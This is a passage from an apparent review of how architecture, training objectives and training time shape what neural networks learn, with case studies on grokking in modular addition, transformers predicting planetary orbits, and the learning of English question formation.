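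Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, attribute the delay to a late move from the lazy regime to the rich one, in which the network learns features that generalize. They analyze a network learning the square of a weighted sum of D inputs. To generalize, it needs on the order of D² examples with its starting features but only on the order of D with learned features. For D = 100, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 examples versus 100, so a network trained on 1,000 examples can fit the data early but generalize only after its features have changed.

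Kumar and colleagues controlled the delay by scaling the network's output, which is one way to make training lazy. A large scale lengthened the delay, and a small one removed it. Adjusting the scale also removed grokking in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. *Position* therefore describes grokking as the result of poorly chosen starting weights.

The role of weight decay is less settled. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, grokking did not occur without regularization. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) argues that on large training sets a general mechanism is more efficient than memorization, so weight decay strengthens the general mechanism and weakens the memorized solution. *Omnigrok* (2022) predicts that halving the weight decay doubles the time the network takes to generalize, but at very low weight decay the network generalized sooner than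 predicted.

Kumar and colleagues also trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay. It still grokked, and its weights grew during training, so shrinking weights cannot be the general explanation. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) suggests combining the accounts, with weight decay triggering or speeding up the move from lazy to rich learning. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal role of weight size as still unclear.

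Architecture also affects the delay before generalization. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), networks with GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, generalized about four times as fast as networks with ReLU units, though the ReLU times varied widely. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) reports that moving the layer normalization changed the rate of grokking, and *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) reports architectural changes that remove the memorization phase.

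### Adding angles with a clock

Nanda and colleagues found that their network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this algorithm the clock. For 50 + 20 with modulus 59, it works as follows:

1. Each number t sits on the circle at the angle θ_t = 360° × t/59. The number 50 is at 305.1°, with coordinates (0.575, −0.818), and 20 is at 122.0°, with coordinates (−0.530, 0.848).
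2. The network multiplies coordinates to add the angles. It computes cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a cos θ_b − sin θ_a sin θ_b = 0.389 and sin(θ_a + θ_b) = sin θ_a cos θ_b + cos θ_a sin θ_b = 0.921. This point lies at 67.1°.
3. The logit of each answer c is cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c). It reaches its maximum of 1 at c = 11, which also sits at 67.1°.

A trained network uses several circles at once. At frequency k, consecutive numbers are k steps apart on the circle, so each circle puts the numbers in a different order. Adding the logits from all the circles makes the correct answer stand out more.

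### Averaging points with a pizza

Zhong and colleagues discovered a different algorithm in transformers whose attention is uniform. They named it the pizza because it works inside the circle:

1. The numbers sit on the same circle as before.
2. The network averages the two points. For 50 and 20, the midpoint is (0.022, 0.015). It lies in the direction 33.6°, which is half of 67.1°.
3. The network doubles this direction using absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly equal to cos 2t.
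4. The logit of each answer c is approximately |cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2)| cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c), which is again largest at c = 11.

The absolute values are necessary because the midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, but not always on the same side of it. For example, 30 and 40 give 11, as do 50 and 20, but the two midpoints are on opposite sides. The slices of the pizza are the regions around these lines. The doubling formula is crude, giving 0.28 instead of 0.39 at 33.6°, but trained networks improve on it by combining many hidden units, with one network using 44 for a single circle.

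The factor |cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2)| is the main difference from the clock. It makes the logits small when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, as 50 and 20 are. Here the factor is 0.027, so 11's lead over 12 shrinks from 0.0057 in the clock to 0.00015 in the pizza. Other circles can make up for this. The pizza network that Zhong and colleagues analyzed used frequencies 3, 17 and 44. Adding the pizza logits from these three circles with equal weight gives 11 a lead of 0.94 over 12.

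When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from this network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at certain differences between a and b. With one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula. In a transformer with standard attention, accuracy with a single circle did not depend on the difference between a and b.

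### Varying the strength of attention

As in a vision transformer, attention here mixes the symbols' lists in proportions that the network normally computes from their contents. Zhong and colleagues blended these proportions, the attention weights M, with a table J in which every weight is 1:

M′ = rM + (1 − r)J

At r = 1 the network has standard attention, and at r = 0 it has uniform attention, whatever the inputs. The researchers trained one-layer transformers with random values of r between 0 and 1, first with a width (the length of each symbol's list of numbers) of 128, then with random widths from 32 to 512. Every network trained on 80% of the sums for 20,000 epochs with the same optimizer and weight decay. The researchers discarded runs that did not reach 100% accuracy on the remaining sums.

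"The Clock and the Pizza" uses two measures to tell the algorithms apart. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. It is close to 1 for the pizza, which processes the two embeddings in the same way, and lower for the clock. Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's logit depends on the difference a − b. It is the average spread of that logit among input pairs with the same difference, divided by its spread across all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference determines the logit, as in the pizza.

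| Example network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform attention (pizza) | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Standard attention (clock) | 0.33 | 0.85 |

Such measures are needed because the clock and pizza formulas overlap. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) calculates that the clock's wave patterns explain 81% of the variance in an artificial pizza's logits, and that the pizza's patterns explain 81% of the variance in an artificial clock's logits.

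At a width of 128, the networks switched from the pizza to the clock as r increased. Wider networks switched at a higher r, and the boundary between the two algorithms was almost a straight line in r and width. The switch also appeared with GELU units, with separate embeddings for the two inputs, and with an added equals sign.

The switch is a tendency, not a strict rule. After several tries at a width of 1,024, Zhong and colleagues found a network with standard attention that used the pizza algorithm. The main comparison also leaves out most networks, because only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles. The rest used lines or more complicated curves that nobody has analyzed in detail. Among transformers with two to four layers, between 6% and 12% used circles.

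### Why multiplication makes the clock easier to reach

The clock algorithm has to multiply a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b. Standard attention can compute such products because it multiplies the content of one symbol by an attention weight that can depend on the other. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) likewise describes one factor as coming from the content and the other from the attention weights.

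Uniform attention only adds the symbols' lists together. Zhong and colleagues prove that any linear combination of the coordinates that treats a and b alike contains the factor cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2). This factor distinguishes the pizza from the clock, and it is present before the first ReLU unit. The later layers would have to divide it out to produce the clock's logits. The pizza needs only absolute values, and two ReLU units can compute each one, since |z| = relu(z) + relu(−z).

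A network with uniform attention can still solve the task. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* cites a proof by Huang and Li that a uniform sum of the inputs is enough for perfect modular addition. It also cites their result that the required width grows with the modulus for ReLU units but stays constant for sine units.

Between the extremes, the size of the weights may help explain the switch. At r = 0.5, the part of attention that depends on the inputs is half as strong, so other weights must be larger to produce the same product. Weight decay would then penalize the clock more, much as the architecture determined the penalty on each function in the linear networks. This is a conjecture, because the main experiment kept the weight decay fixed. Zhong and colleagues explain the effect of width differently, arguing that the linear layers become relatively more powerful in a wider network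 because they process longer lists of numbers, while each attention weight is still a single number.

One training run suggests that the pizza algorithm can also develop first when multiplication is available. In that run, a network with standard attention showed a pizza-like pattern early, which gradually faded as the clock algorithm replaced it.

Experiments with other architectures support the link with multiplication. In *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026), networks whose layers multiply two signals learned internal tables with the regular wave structure of modular addition, while networks that apply a function such as ReLU to each signal separately did not.

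### A general algorithm behind both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of a single, more general algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. With the original theorem, you can identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

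Because 59 is prime, the task can't be split into smaller moduli in this way. But on each circle, a ReLU unit can respond to a group of answers that lie close together. A wrong answer that is close to 11 on one circle is usually far from it on another, so combining several circles identifies 11.

McCracken and colleagues prove that a few randomly chosen frequencies are usually enough. Suppose each frequency contributes equally to the logits, and we want a 90% chance that the correct answer's logit exceeds every other logit by more than 10% of its own value. Their bound then requires five frequencies for a modulus of 59 and nine for a modulus of 5,900. In experiments with fully connected networks and both kinds of transformer, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. Most units in the first hidden layer closely followed the same formula, a wave in a plus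 a wave in b.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock does not occur naturally. They grouped the hidden units by frequency and studied the signals entering each group. If the waves in a and b have the same phase (starting angle), these signals depend only on the sum of the two embedded points, as in the pizza. In both the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation in these signals, and the signals plotted in those dimensions filled the same disc.

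They also tested a fully connected network that receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. Its signals needed four dimensions and formed a torus (the surface of a ring), which keeps the angles of a and b separate. They treat the disc as a flattened torus and conclude that all these networks learn versions of one solution.

### Does the architectural effect disappear?

Architecture still has an effect under this unification. McCracken and colleagues accept that very different clock and pizza circuits can carry out their general algorithm, and they find another effect of architecture. When a fully connected network with one hidden layer receives the symbols without trainable embeddings, it learns all 29 available frequencies for a modulus of 59. Adding trainable embeddings or a second hidden layer reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

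The stronger claim by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues is harder to reconcile with their own measurements. They trained hundreds of networks and compared the distributions of several properties using a statistical distance that is zero for identical distributions:

| Comparison | Inputs that activate each unit most | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform and standard attention | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
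| Adding and concatenating the embeddings | 0.29 | 1.35 | 1.25 |

The two kinds of attention are nearly alike in where their units respond most, but they differ clearly in gradient symmetricity. All these differences are statistically significant, although neither of Zhong and colleagues' measures classifies every network correctly. Some units in the networks with standard attention also contain a wave in a + b, which the clock requires. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues interpret this as a sign that attention acts as a weak nonlinear step.

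These networks also used different learning rates and weight decay for each kind of attention, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention as well as the original experiment did. The comparison still weakens the idea of two entirely separate algorithms. The evidence fits a shared method of locating the answer on several circles, with the architecture influencing how the network combines a and b. Whether the network adds or concatenates the embeddings seems to matter more than the type of attention. Zhong and colleagues had already noticed that concatenation gave radically different results.

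Later papers differ in how they describe the solutions. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) presents the clock and the pizza as distinct solutions and then cites the unification, while *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the standard transformer as using the clock.

The learning rule can also change the solution. *Grokking Can Be Steered* compared ordinary training with Adam to an alternative rule called DFC, using a modulus of 31. To keep 95% of their accuracy, the networks needed 6.7 frequencies on average with Adam and 9.3 with DFC. Distance irrelevance was above 0.97 under every rule tested, which is closer to the clock algorithm's value than to the pizza algorithm's.

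### From a toy task to larger models

Some of these mechanisms carry over to related tasks. *The Discrete-Log Clock* finds that a transformer can turn modular multiplication into addition by representing numbers as powers of the same base and adding the exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 equals 3² and 6 equals 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which equals 5.

Large language models also contain addition mechanisms. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, which has about eight billion weights. The model uses the same base-10 addition mechanism for ordinary sums, months and weekdays. It runs several computations in parallel. Like the circles in the small networks, each is ambiguous alone, but together they identify the answer. This does not show that the strength of attention determines which algorithm a large model learns.

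Modular addition also has only one right answer for every pair of inputs. The memorized and general solutions give different answers to new sums, which is why grokking is visible in test accuracy. The clock and the pizza give the same answers to all 3,481 sums and differ only in their logits and internal signals. The attention experiment therefore shows that architecture can affect how a network computes a correct answer, but it can't show whether architecture affects which answer the network gives. Testing that requires a task in which two solutions both predict well on some inputs but make different predictions on others.

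## Predicting planets: fitting ellipses or computing forces

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move along ellipses. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force that pulls each planet towards the sun. We can predict a planet's next position by fitting an ellipse to its past positions and continuing along it, or by computing the force and working out how it bends the planet's path. Both methods work for one planet and one star. If a second star passes close by, the path stops being an ellipse, and only the force method still works.

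In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits learns Newton's mechanics. They simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each and recorded the coordinates of every body at regular intervals. The coordinates ranged from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU), where one AU is the distance from the Earth to the sun. The researchers divided this range into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token, a separate symbol like the numbers in modular addition.

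The transformer had 109 million weights, about as many as the smallest version of the language model GPT-2, and learned to predict the next position in each sequence. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than if it had assumed that the planet stays where it is.

### The inductive bias probe

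Accurate positions do not reveal which method the transformer uses. Vafa and colleagues therefore designed a test, the inductive bias probe, that examines how a trained model learns something new. In Newton's mechanics, the relative positions, relative velocities and masses of the bodies determine all later motion. Together they form the state. A model that has learned this mechanics should rely on the state when it has to generalize from a few examples of a new task. The probe has four steps:

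1. Create 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In each dataset, the target is a different linear function of the state.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the trained transformer on each dataset, which means continuing its training on the new task.
3. Record the predictions of all 100 copies on the same new inputs.
4. Compare them with the predictions of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state and learns the same tasks.

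If two inputs have the same state, they have the same target in every task, so every copy of a model that generalizes from the state should make matching predictions for them. The transformer often made similar predictions for inputs with very different states and different predictions for inputs with very similar states.

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer to predict force. Given labels for 1% of the points on our solar system's orbits, it predicted the force vectors poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula, to fit its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none close to the correct law, F ∝ m₁m₂/r². One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When the predictions came from an oracle with access to the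 true state, the search found the correct law all five times.

The size of the force on a planet is hard to infer from its orbit alone, because a planet twice as heavy would follow almost the same orbit under twice the force. To allow for this, the researchers rescaled the forces for our solar system so that the largest in each orbit was 1, and in the larger test they supplied two labeled points from every test orbit. Training on pairs of bodies with similar masses did not improve the results.

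A further experiment with the board game Othello suggests how the objective affects which solution training finds. Different boards can allow the same legal moves, and training a model to predict the next move does little to make it distinguish such boards. On new tasks, the trained models confused boards with the same legal moves more often than boards with different ones.

Architecture also mattered in a simpler task, where the state was a walker's position on a line with five places. On a measure of whether a network treats equal positions alike, where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48. Four recurrent and state-space networks, which carry a running summary from step to step, were trained on the same objective and scored between 0.57 and 0.78.

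### Three changes to the training setup

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, asked why the transformer had not learned about forces and changed its training in three ways:

| Change | Kind of change |
|---|---|
| Coordinates as ordinary numbers with squared error, in place of tokens with cross-entropy | Input format and objective, with new first and last layers |
| Random noise added to past positions during training | Data, which also changes the objective |
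| A shorter attention window | Architecture |

They say their results show that simple architectural choices decide whether a model becomes "a curve-fitter or a physicist", but only the third change is mainly architectural.

### Positions as tokens or as numbers

Token embeddings are random at the start of training, so a bin is no more closely related to its neighbour than to a bin on the far side of the solar system. Cross-entropy loss does not directly teach the model which bins are close together, because it depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct bin. The loss is the same whether the remaining probability goes to the next bin or to one 50 AU away, whereas squared error penalizes the distant guess far more.

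Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the embeddings of Vafa and colleagues' trained transformer. A linear probe finds the weighted sum of internal signals that best matches a known quantity. This sum recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. For coordinates spread evenly over the range, this means a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the sun to Saturn. When they plotted a circular orbit from the recovered coordinates, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds.

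Liu and colleagues argue that a model without an accurate map cannot compute distances, and therefore cannot compute gravity. However, this transformer's predicted positions were off by much less than 11 AU, so it must have used precise information about position in a form that the linear probe missed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map could be nonlinear. The poor linear map may have made forces harder to learn, but it does not prove that the transformer could not learn them.

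To find out when a good map forms, they trained two-layer transformers on a simpler task, predicting points on sine waves. The shortfall of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D^(−1.15) V^(1.33)

where D is the amount of training data and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Doubling V makes the shortfall about 2.5 times as large, while doubling D divides it by about 2.2. A finer division of space therefore needs more data to produce an equally good map. Longer embeddings hardly helped beyond about eight numbers per token.

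The formula covers vocabularies of 64 to 1,024 tokens and should not be extended to the original transformer. For a vocabulary of 7,000 and the 20 billion training tokens that Vafa and colleagues used, it would predict a shortfall far below 0.001, but the measured shortfall is 0.14. Liu and colleagues found that with a vocabulary of 7,000, progress slowed markedly as they trained on more data. Reducing the vocabulary to 128 greatly improved the map, but the coarser bins also limit how precisely a model can predict.

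### Noise in the training data

With ordinary numbers, the model doesn't need to learn a map, but Vafa and colleagues had tried them and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to accumulating errors. To predict many steps ahead, the model uses each prediction as input for the next, so a small mistake leads to a larger one. In their tests, the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Tokens limit this drift because the output must be one of a fixed set of values.

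The remedy was to train on imperfect histories. With r for a position, ε for random noise and σ for its size, the new objective was

L = Σ ‖rᵢ₊₁ − f(rᵢ + σεᵢ, …, r₀ + σε₀)‖²

The target is still the true next position, so the model learns to correct errors in its input. The test used simulated planets around one star, with orbits between 0.5 and 2 units in size. Given 50 positions, the model had to generate the next 50. An intermediate noise level of σ = 0.1 worked best.

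With the best noise level, models that used numbers had smaller errors than models that used tokens at every training size tested. Without noise, the models that used numbers could do worse than the best token models when there was a lot of training data, as there was in the original experiment.

### Why two positions are enough

Even with these two changes, Liu and colleagues found that a transformer with a long attention window represented ellipses better than forces. They then shortened the window to two positions, because Newton's law of motion is second-order: the force determines the acceleration, which is the change in velocity. Two positions suffice for the next prediction, as follows:

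1. The last step, rₜ − rₜ₋₁, gives the planet's velocity. Without a force, the planet would repeat that step and reach 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁.
2. An acceleration a shifts the next position by about aΔt², where Δt is the time between positions.
3. Newton's law of gravity gives a = −GM rₜ/‖rₜ‖³, where GM is the strength of the star's pull. This depends only on the current position.

Together,

rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ − GM Δt² rₜ/‖rₜ‖³

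Liu and colleagues used GM = 1 and a time step of Δt = 0.2. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves from (0.9801, −0.1987) to (1, 0) in one step. Without a force, it would continue to (1.0199, 0.1987). Gravity subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, which gives (0.9799, 0.1987). The true position is (0.9801, 0.1987). The prediction needs two past positions because planets at the same place can move in different directions.

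The calculation also needs GM, which was the same for every orbit in this dataset, but in Vafa and colleagues' main dataset the mass of the star varied tenfold. If GM were 4 in the example, the same two positions would lead to a first coordinate of about 0.86 instead of 0.98. A network given only two positions cannot distinguish these cases, but a third position would be enough to determine the strength of the pull. The two-position window therefore builds in the fact that Newton's equation is second-order, and it works only because all the stars have the same mass.

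### What the window changed

Liu and colleagues used linear probes again, this time on the signals inside the trained networks. They looked for the strength and components of the force, and for quantities that describe the ellipse, such as the lengths of its axes. They report the best R² from any layer:

| Attention window | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

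At intermediate window lengths, the networks shifted steadily from one pattern to the other. Liu and colleagues conclude that a short window leads to a Newtonian solution and a long one to a Keplerian solution. A short window restricts the network to recent positions, much as small patches restrict an image generator to nearby pixels. The network could still fit an ellipse, because two exact positions and a known GM determine the whole ellipse.

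Networks with longer windows predicted more accurately, so someone who did not know Newton's law and chose the window by prediction error would choose a long one and get the ellipse solution. The researchers chose a window of two because they already knew what kind of law they wanted the network to find.

The noise may also have favoured ellipses. At σ = 0.1, a velocity computed from two noisy positions has a typical error of 0.7 in each coordinate, compared with a speed of 1 for a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1. A network given 100 positions can average out much of this noise by fitting the whole orbit. Liu and colleagues likewise attribute the accuracy of the long-window networks to the ellipse method's resistance to noise. Varying the noise and the window together would show how much each affects which solution the network learns.

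### Whether the network uses the force

A linear probe can find information that the network never uses. Vafa and colleagues had already objected that standard probes cannot identify which description of the state a network uses when several can be read from its signals. Both networks here contain much information about both forces and ellipses.

The equation for two positions gives another reason for caution, because it can be rearranged to show that the acceleration is approximately (rₜ₊₁ − 2rₜ + rₜ₋₁)/Δt². A layer that linearly encodes the previous, current and predicted next positions therefore also linearly encodes both components of the force, however the network made its prediction. This does not explain why the probe also recovered the strength of the force, which is not a linear function of the positions. But the strength depends only on the current position, so an untrained network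 with the same window would be a useful control.

A stronger test would change the force signal inside the network and see how the prediction changes. In the example above, doubling the force should move the first coordinate from about 0.98 to 0.94. In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) ran similar tests on transformers that predicted the motion of an oscillating spring. They required causal evidence as well as correlations before concluding that the transformers used a particular numerical method.

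Such interventions can support or weaken the conclusions drawn from a probe. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), researchers replaced a transformer's internal representation of interacting agents' beliefs with one from a different sequence, and its predictions changed to match that sequence. By contrast, *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that interventions in video generators did not have their largest effect in the layers where physical information was easiest to read. Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes for the planets, so their results show which quantities each network represents well but not how it computes the next position.

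They speculate that a model that has learned the force should do better in situations unlike its training data. A test would also need to separate the effect of a short window from the effect of computing forces. If a rocket engine fired briefly and put a planet on a new orbit, the old orbit would drop out of a two-position window after two observations, whether the network computed forces or ellipses. Adding a second star would be a harder test, and the short-window network might fail it too, because its training only required the pull of one star at a fixed place.

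### Other ways to encourage a force solution

In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the paper, Liu argues that several world models can be equally good when a network has only one task. One proposed remedy is to train on more varied systems, including chaotic ones, where continuing an ellipse fails. Another is to make only some attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) local, since making every head local would harm tasks that need a long memory.

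In the abstract of the conference version of *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu and colleagues still claim that correct world models are impossible to learn without simple biases like theirs. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested a different set of biases. They kept the 7,000 bins, the next-token objective and the full history, and trained on pairs of bodies with varying masses.

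One experiment added a term to the objective that trained the network to report the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Averaged over three training runs, the mean squared error of the network's position forecasts fell from 1.08 to 0.14 AU². The unmodified network's average came mostly from one bad run, but the new objective also did better in all five runs of a larger comparison. Against a control whose extra target was not constant, it did better in only three of the five runs, so the benefit may not come from the conservation law.

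Another experiment changed the architecture by adding a module that computes a planet's next movement from the relative positions and motions of the bodies. The error fell to 0.06 AU², from 0.20 AU² for a network that used the same coordinates without the module. However, the angular momentum of the predicted orbits drifted more, so the forecasts became more accurate without agreeing more closely with the physical law.

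Christou and colleagues tested how well each network could predict forces by fine-tuning it on 25 labeled points per orbit, a behavioural test like that of Vafa and colleagues. The network that did best used positions relative to the star and was also trained to predict how its internal signals change over time. Averaged over 16 orbits, the cosine of the angle between predicted and true force was 0.54 for this network and 0.34 for the unmodified one, equivalent to constant errors of 57 and 70 degrees. The improvement suggests that a network can become better at learning forces without a short window, but the predictions are still far from Newton's law, and the comparison used only one pretraining run per network.

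## Turning statements into questions: word order or sentence structure

To turn "The dog will run" into a question, an English speaker moves the auxiliary (helping) verb "will" to the front. "The dog that can bark will run" has two auxiliaries, "can" and "will". Someone who has only practised on simple sentences could have learned either of these rules:

- The **word-order rule** moves the first auxiliary and gives "Can the dog that bark will run?"
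- The **structural rule** moves the auxiliary of the main clause and gives "Will the dog that can bark run?"

Only the structural rule produces correct English, and it requires treating "the dog that can bark" as a unit. Researchers can tell which of the two rules a network follows from the first word of its output, whereas with the planets they had to look for traces of force inside the network.

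The example comes from a long debate in linguistics. Noam Chomsky claimed that children rarely hear questions that distinguish these rules, yet every English speaker learns the structural one. He concluded that people have an innate bias towards rules based on sentence structure, which is known as the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Other linguists dispute how rare such questions are.

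### Designing the test

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, generated sentences from a small grammar with 75 words. A marker at the end of each sentence indicated whether the network should copy the sentence or turn it into a question. In the question examples, no clause came between the subject and its verb, so the first auxiliary was always the right one to move. The copying examples did include sentences like the one about the barking dog, so the network had seen such sentences but never their question forms.

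McCoy and colleagues then tested the networks on those questions. They scored only the first word, because networks often made unrelated mistakes later in the sentence. They left out sentences in which both auxiliaries were the same. Most networks began the question with one of the two auxiliaries more than 98% of the time, so a score near 0% indicates the word-order rule and a score near 100% indicates the structural rule.

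### Networks shaped like the sentence

McCoy and colleagues first trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word. An encoder network reads the statement and a decoder network writes the output. They combined three types of recurrent unit (SRN, GRU and LSTM) with three types of attention, and trained each combination from 100 random seeds. A seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The median scores were:

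| Recurrent unit | No attention | Attention by position | Attention by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | Failed the ordinary test | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

These design choices have no obvious connection with grammar, yet they changed which rule the networks learned. Compared with attention by position, attention by content raised the SRN's score but lowered the GRU's. Part of the difference between GRUs and LSTMs comes from a function that keeps a GRU's internal values between −1 and 1. Removing it lowered the GRU's score from 78% to 54%, and adding a similar limit to the LSTM raised its score from 5% to 43%. Unbounded values make it easier to count words, which may make the word-order rule easier to learn.

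A second task showed that the high scores did not reflect a general bias towards structure. The networks had to put past-tense sentences into the present. In "my zebra by the yaks swam", the verb should become "swims", to agree with "zebra", rather than "swim", to agree with the nearest noun, "yaks". Every recurrent network that passed the ordinary test scored 4% or less on sentences like this.

A tree-structured network did much better. Its encoder follows the sentence's grammatical tree, combining words into phrases and phrases into a sentence, and its decoder reverses the process. But this network also received the correct tree for every sentence, so McCoy and colleagues ran two controls. They gave the tree network trees that always branched to the right, whatever the grammar, and gave a sequential GRU network the correct trees as brackets in the text.

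| Network | Questions, no correct tree | Questions, correct tree | Tenses, no correct tree | Tenses, correct tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 1% | 35% | 4% | 0% |
| Tree-structured | 5% | 99% | 7% | 94% |

Neither the tree-structured design nor the grammatical information was enough alone. The tree-structured network could also learn the word-order rule perfectly when the training questions followed that rule, so its design influenced which rule it learned but did not prevent it from learning the other.

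McCoy and colleagues concluded that human-like generalization may require syntactic structure in the architecture. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) found a less demanding form of such structure. They gave recurrent networks and transformers a stack, a memory in which only the top item is readable. A network could store "the dog" on the stack, place the contents of the relative clause above it, and remove them when the clause ends. "The dog" would then be back on top when the main verb arrives.

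To make the stack trainable by gradient descent, the network adds and removes items by degrees. If it puts half its weight on adding an item and half on doing nothing, the top of the simpler of the two stacks becomes the average of the new item and the old one. Some networks showed a clear bias towards the structural rule even though they received no grammatical trees. Transformers with a stack that tracks many possible analyses at once did best across several tasks. One model wrote the whole question correctly 32% of the time on average, compared with about 0% in most earlier work and 69% for McCoy and colleagues' tree-structured network.

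### Training for longer

Early tests suggested that transformers learn the word-order rule. In *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021), Petty and Frank concluded that transformers succeed with grammar because of large training sets rather than a useful bias in the architecture.

In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained transformers for 300,000 steps, far beyond the point where the models handled ordinary test sentences perfectly. Stopping at that point, as earlier studies had done, would have given average scores below 40% on questions and below 50% on tenses. By the end of training, the averages rose to somewhat under 90% on questions and 80% on tenses. The delay resembles the grokking of modular addition, except that these networks move from one general rule to another.

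Depth also mattered when Murty and colleagues trained networks with two to ten layers, using ten seeds for each depth. Networks of intermediate depth were the most likely to pass 80%, while very shallow and very deep ones rarely or never did. The most successful depth was also the one at which a tree-structured calculation could most closely imitate the transformer's own. This measure predicted the effect of depth better than the size of the weights, which did not predict it. But the closest trees resembled the correct grammar even in networks that failed the test, so having such trees does not guarantee that a network uses the structural rule.

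Murty and colleagues attributed the earlier failures to stopping training too soon and choosing the wrong depth. But the earlier studies also used a different objective and a separate encoder and decoder, while Murty and colleagues trained a single decoder to predict every word. Comparing early and late scores within their own runs isolates the effect of training time, but several differences could contribute to the gap between their results and those of the earlier transformers.

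### Which words count towards the loss

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues noticed this difference and, in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024), compared five objectives on the same sentences. A training example made up of "my dog will run", the question marker and "will my dog run" has 11 symbols, counting the full stop, the marker and the question mark.

- **Language modelling** predicts each symbol from those before it, and all 11 predictions count towards the loss.
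- **Sequence-to-sequence** training reads the statement with an encoder and predicts the question with a decoder. Only the last five predictions count.
- **Prefix language modelling** also counts only the last five, but uses a single network, as language modelling does.
- **Classification** predicts only which auxiliary should come first.
- **Cloze completion** fills in the places in the question where an auxiliary might belong.

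On English questions, language modelling averaged 76% over five seeds. No other objective matched this, even when Ahuja and colleagues varied the depth, width and number of attention heads. The closest was prefix language modelling with 12 layers, at 60%. Language modelling was also the only objective that did well on all five of their tasks, which included questions in German and changing active sentences to passive. The difference did not show up on ordinary test sentences, where nearly all the networks scored close to 100%.

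Most of these comparisons change more than the objective. The sequence-to-sequence transformer had an encoder as well as a decoder, and 25 million weights instead of 18 million. The cleanest comparison is between language modelling and the version of prefix language modelling in which each symbol can use only earlier ones. These two use the same architecture and data, and differ only in whether predictions within the statement count towards the loss.

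Counting them helped on English questions, but on German questions and passive sentences the prefix version did as well at some network sizes. Each average also covers only five runs, so one run switching from one rule to the other changes it by 20 points, more than the gap between 76% and 60%. Three of the five 12-layer prefix runs learned the structural rule perfectly.

The objective may matter because it changes what the network can learn from the statements. After "the dogs by the cat", a language model has to predict "do" rather than "does", so it must connect the verb to "dogs" and not to the nearest noun. A network trained only to produce the output can copy "do" from the statement without learning this connection. Predicting every word therefore lets the network learn about sentence structure from ordinary statements, even when the question examples fit both rules.

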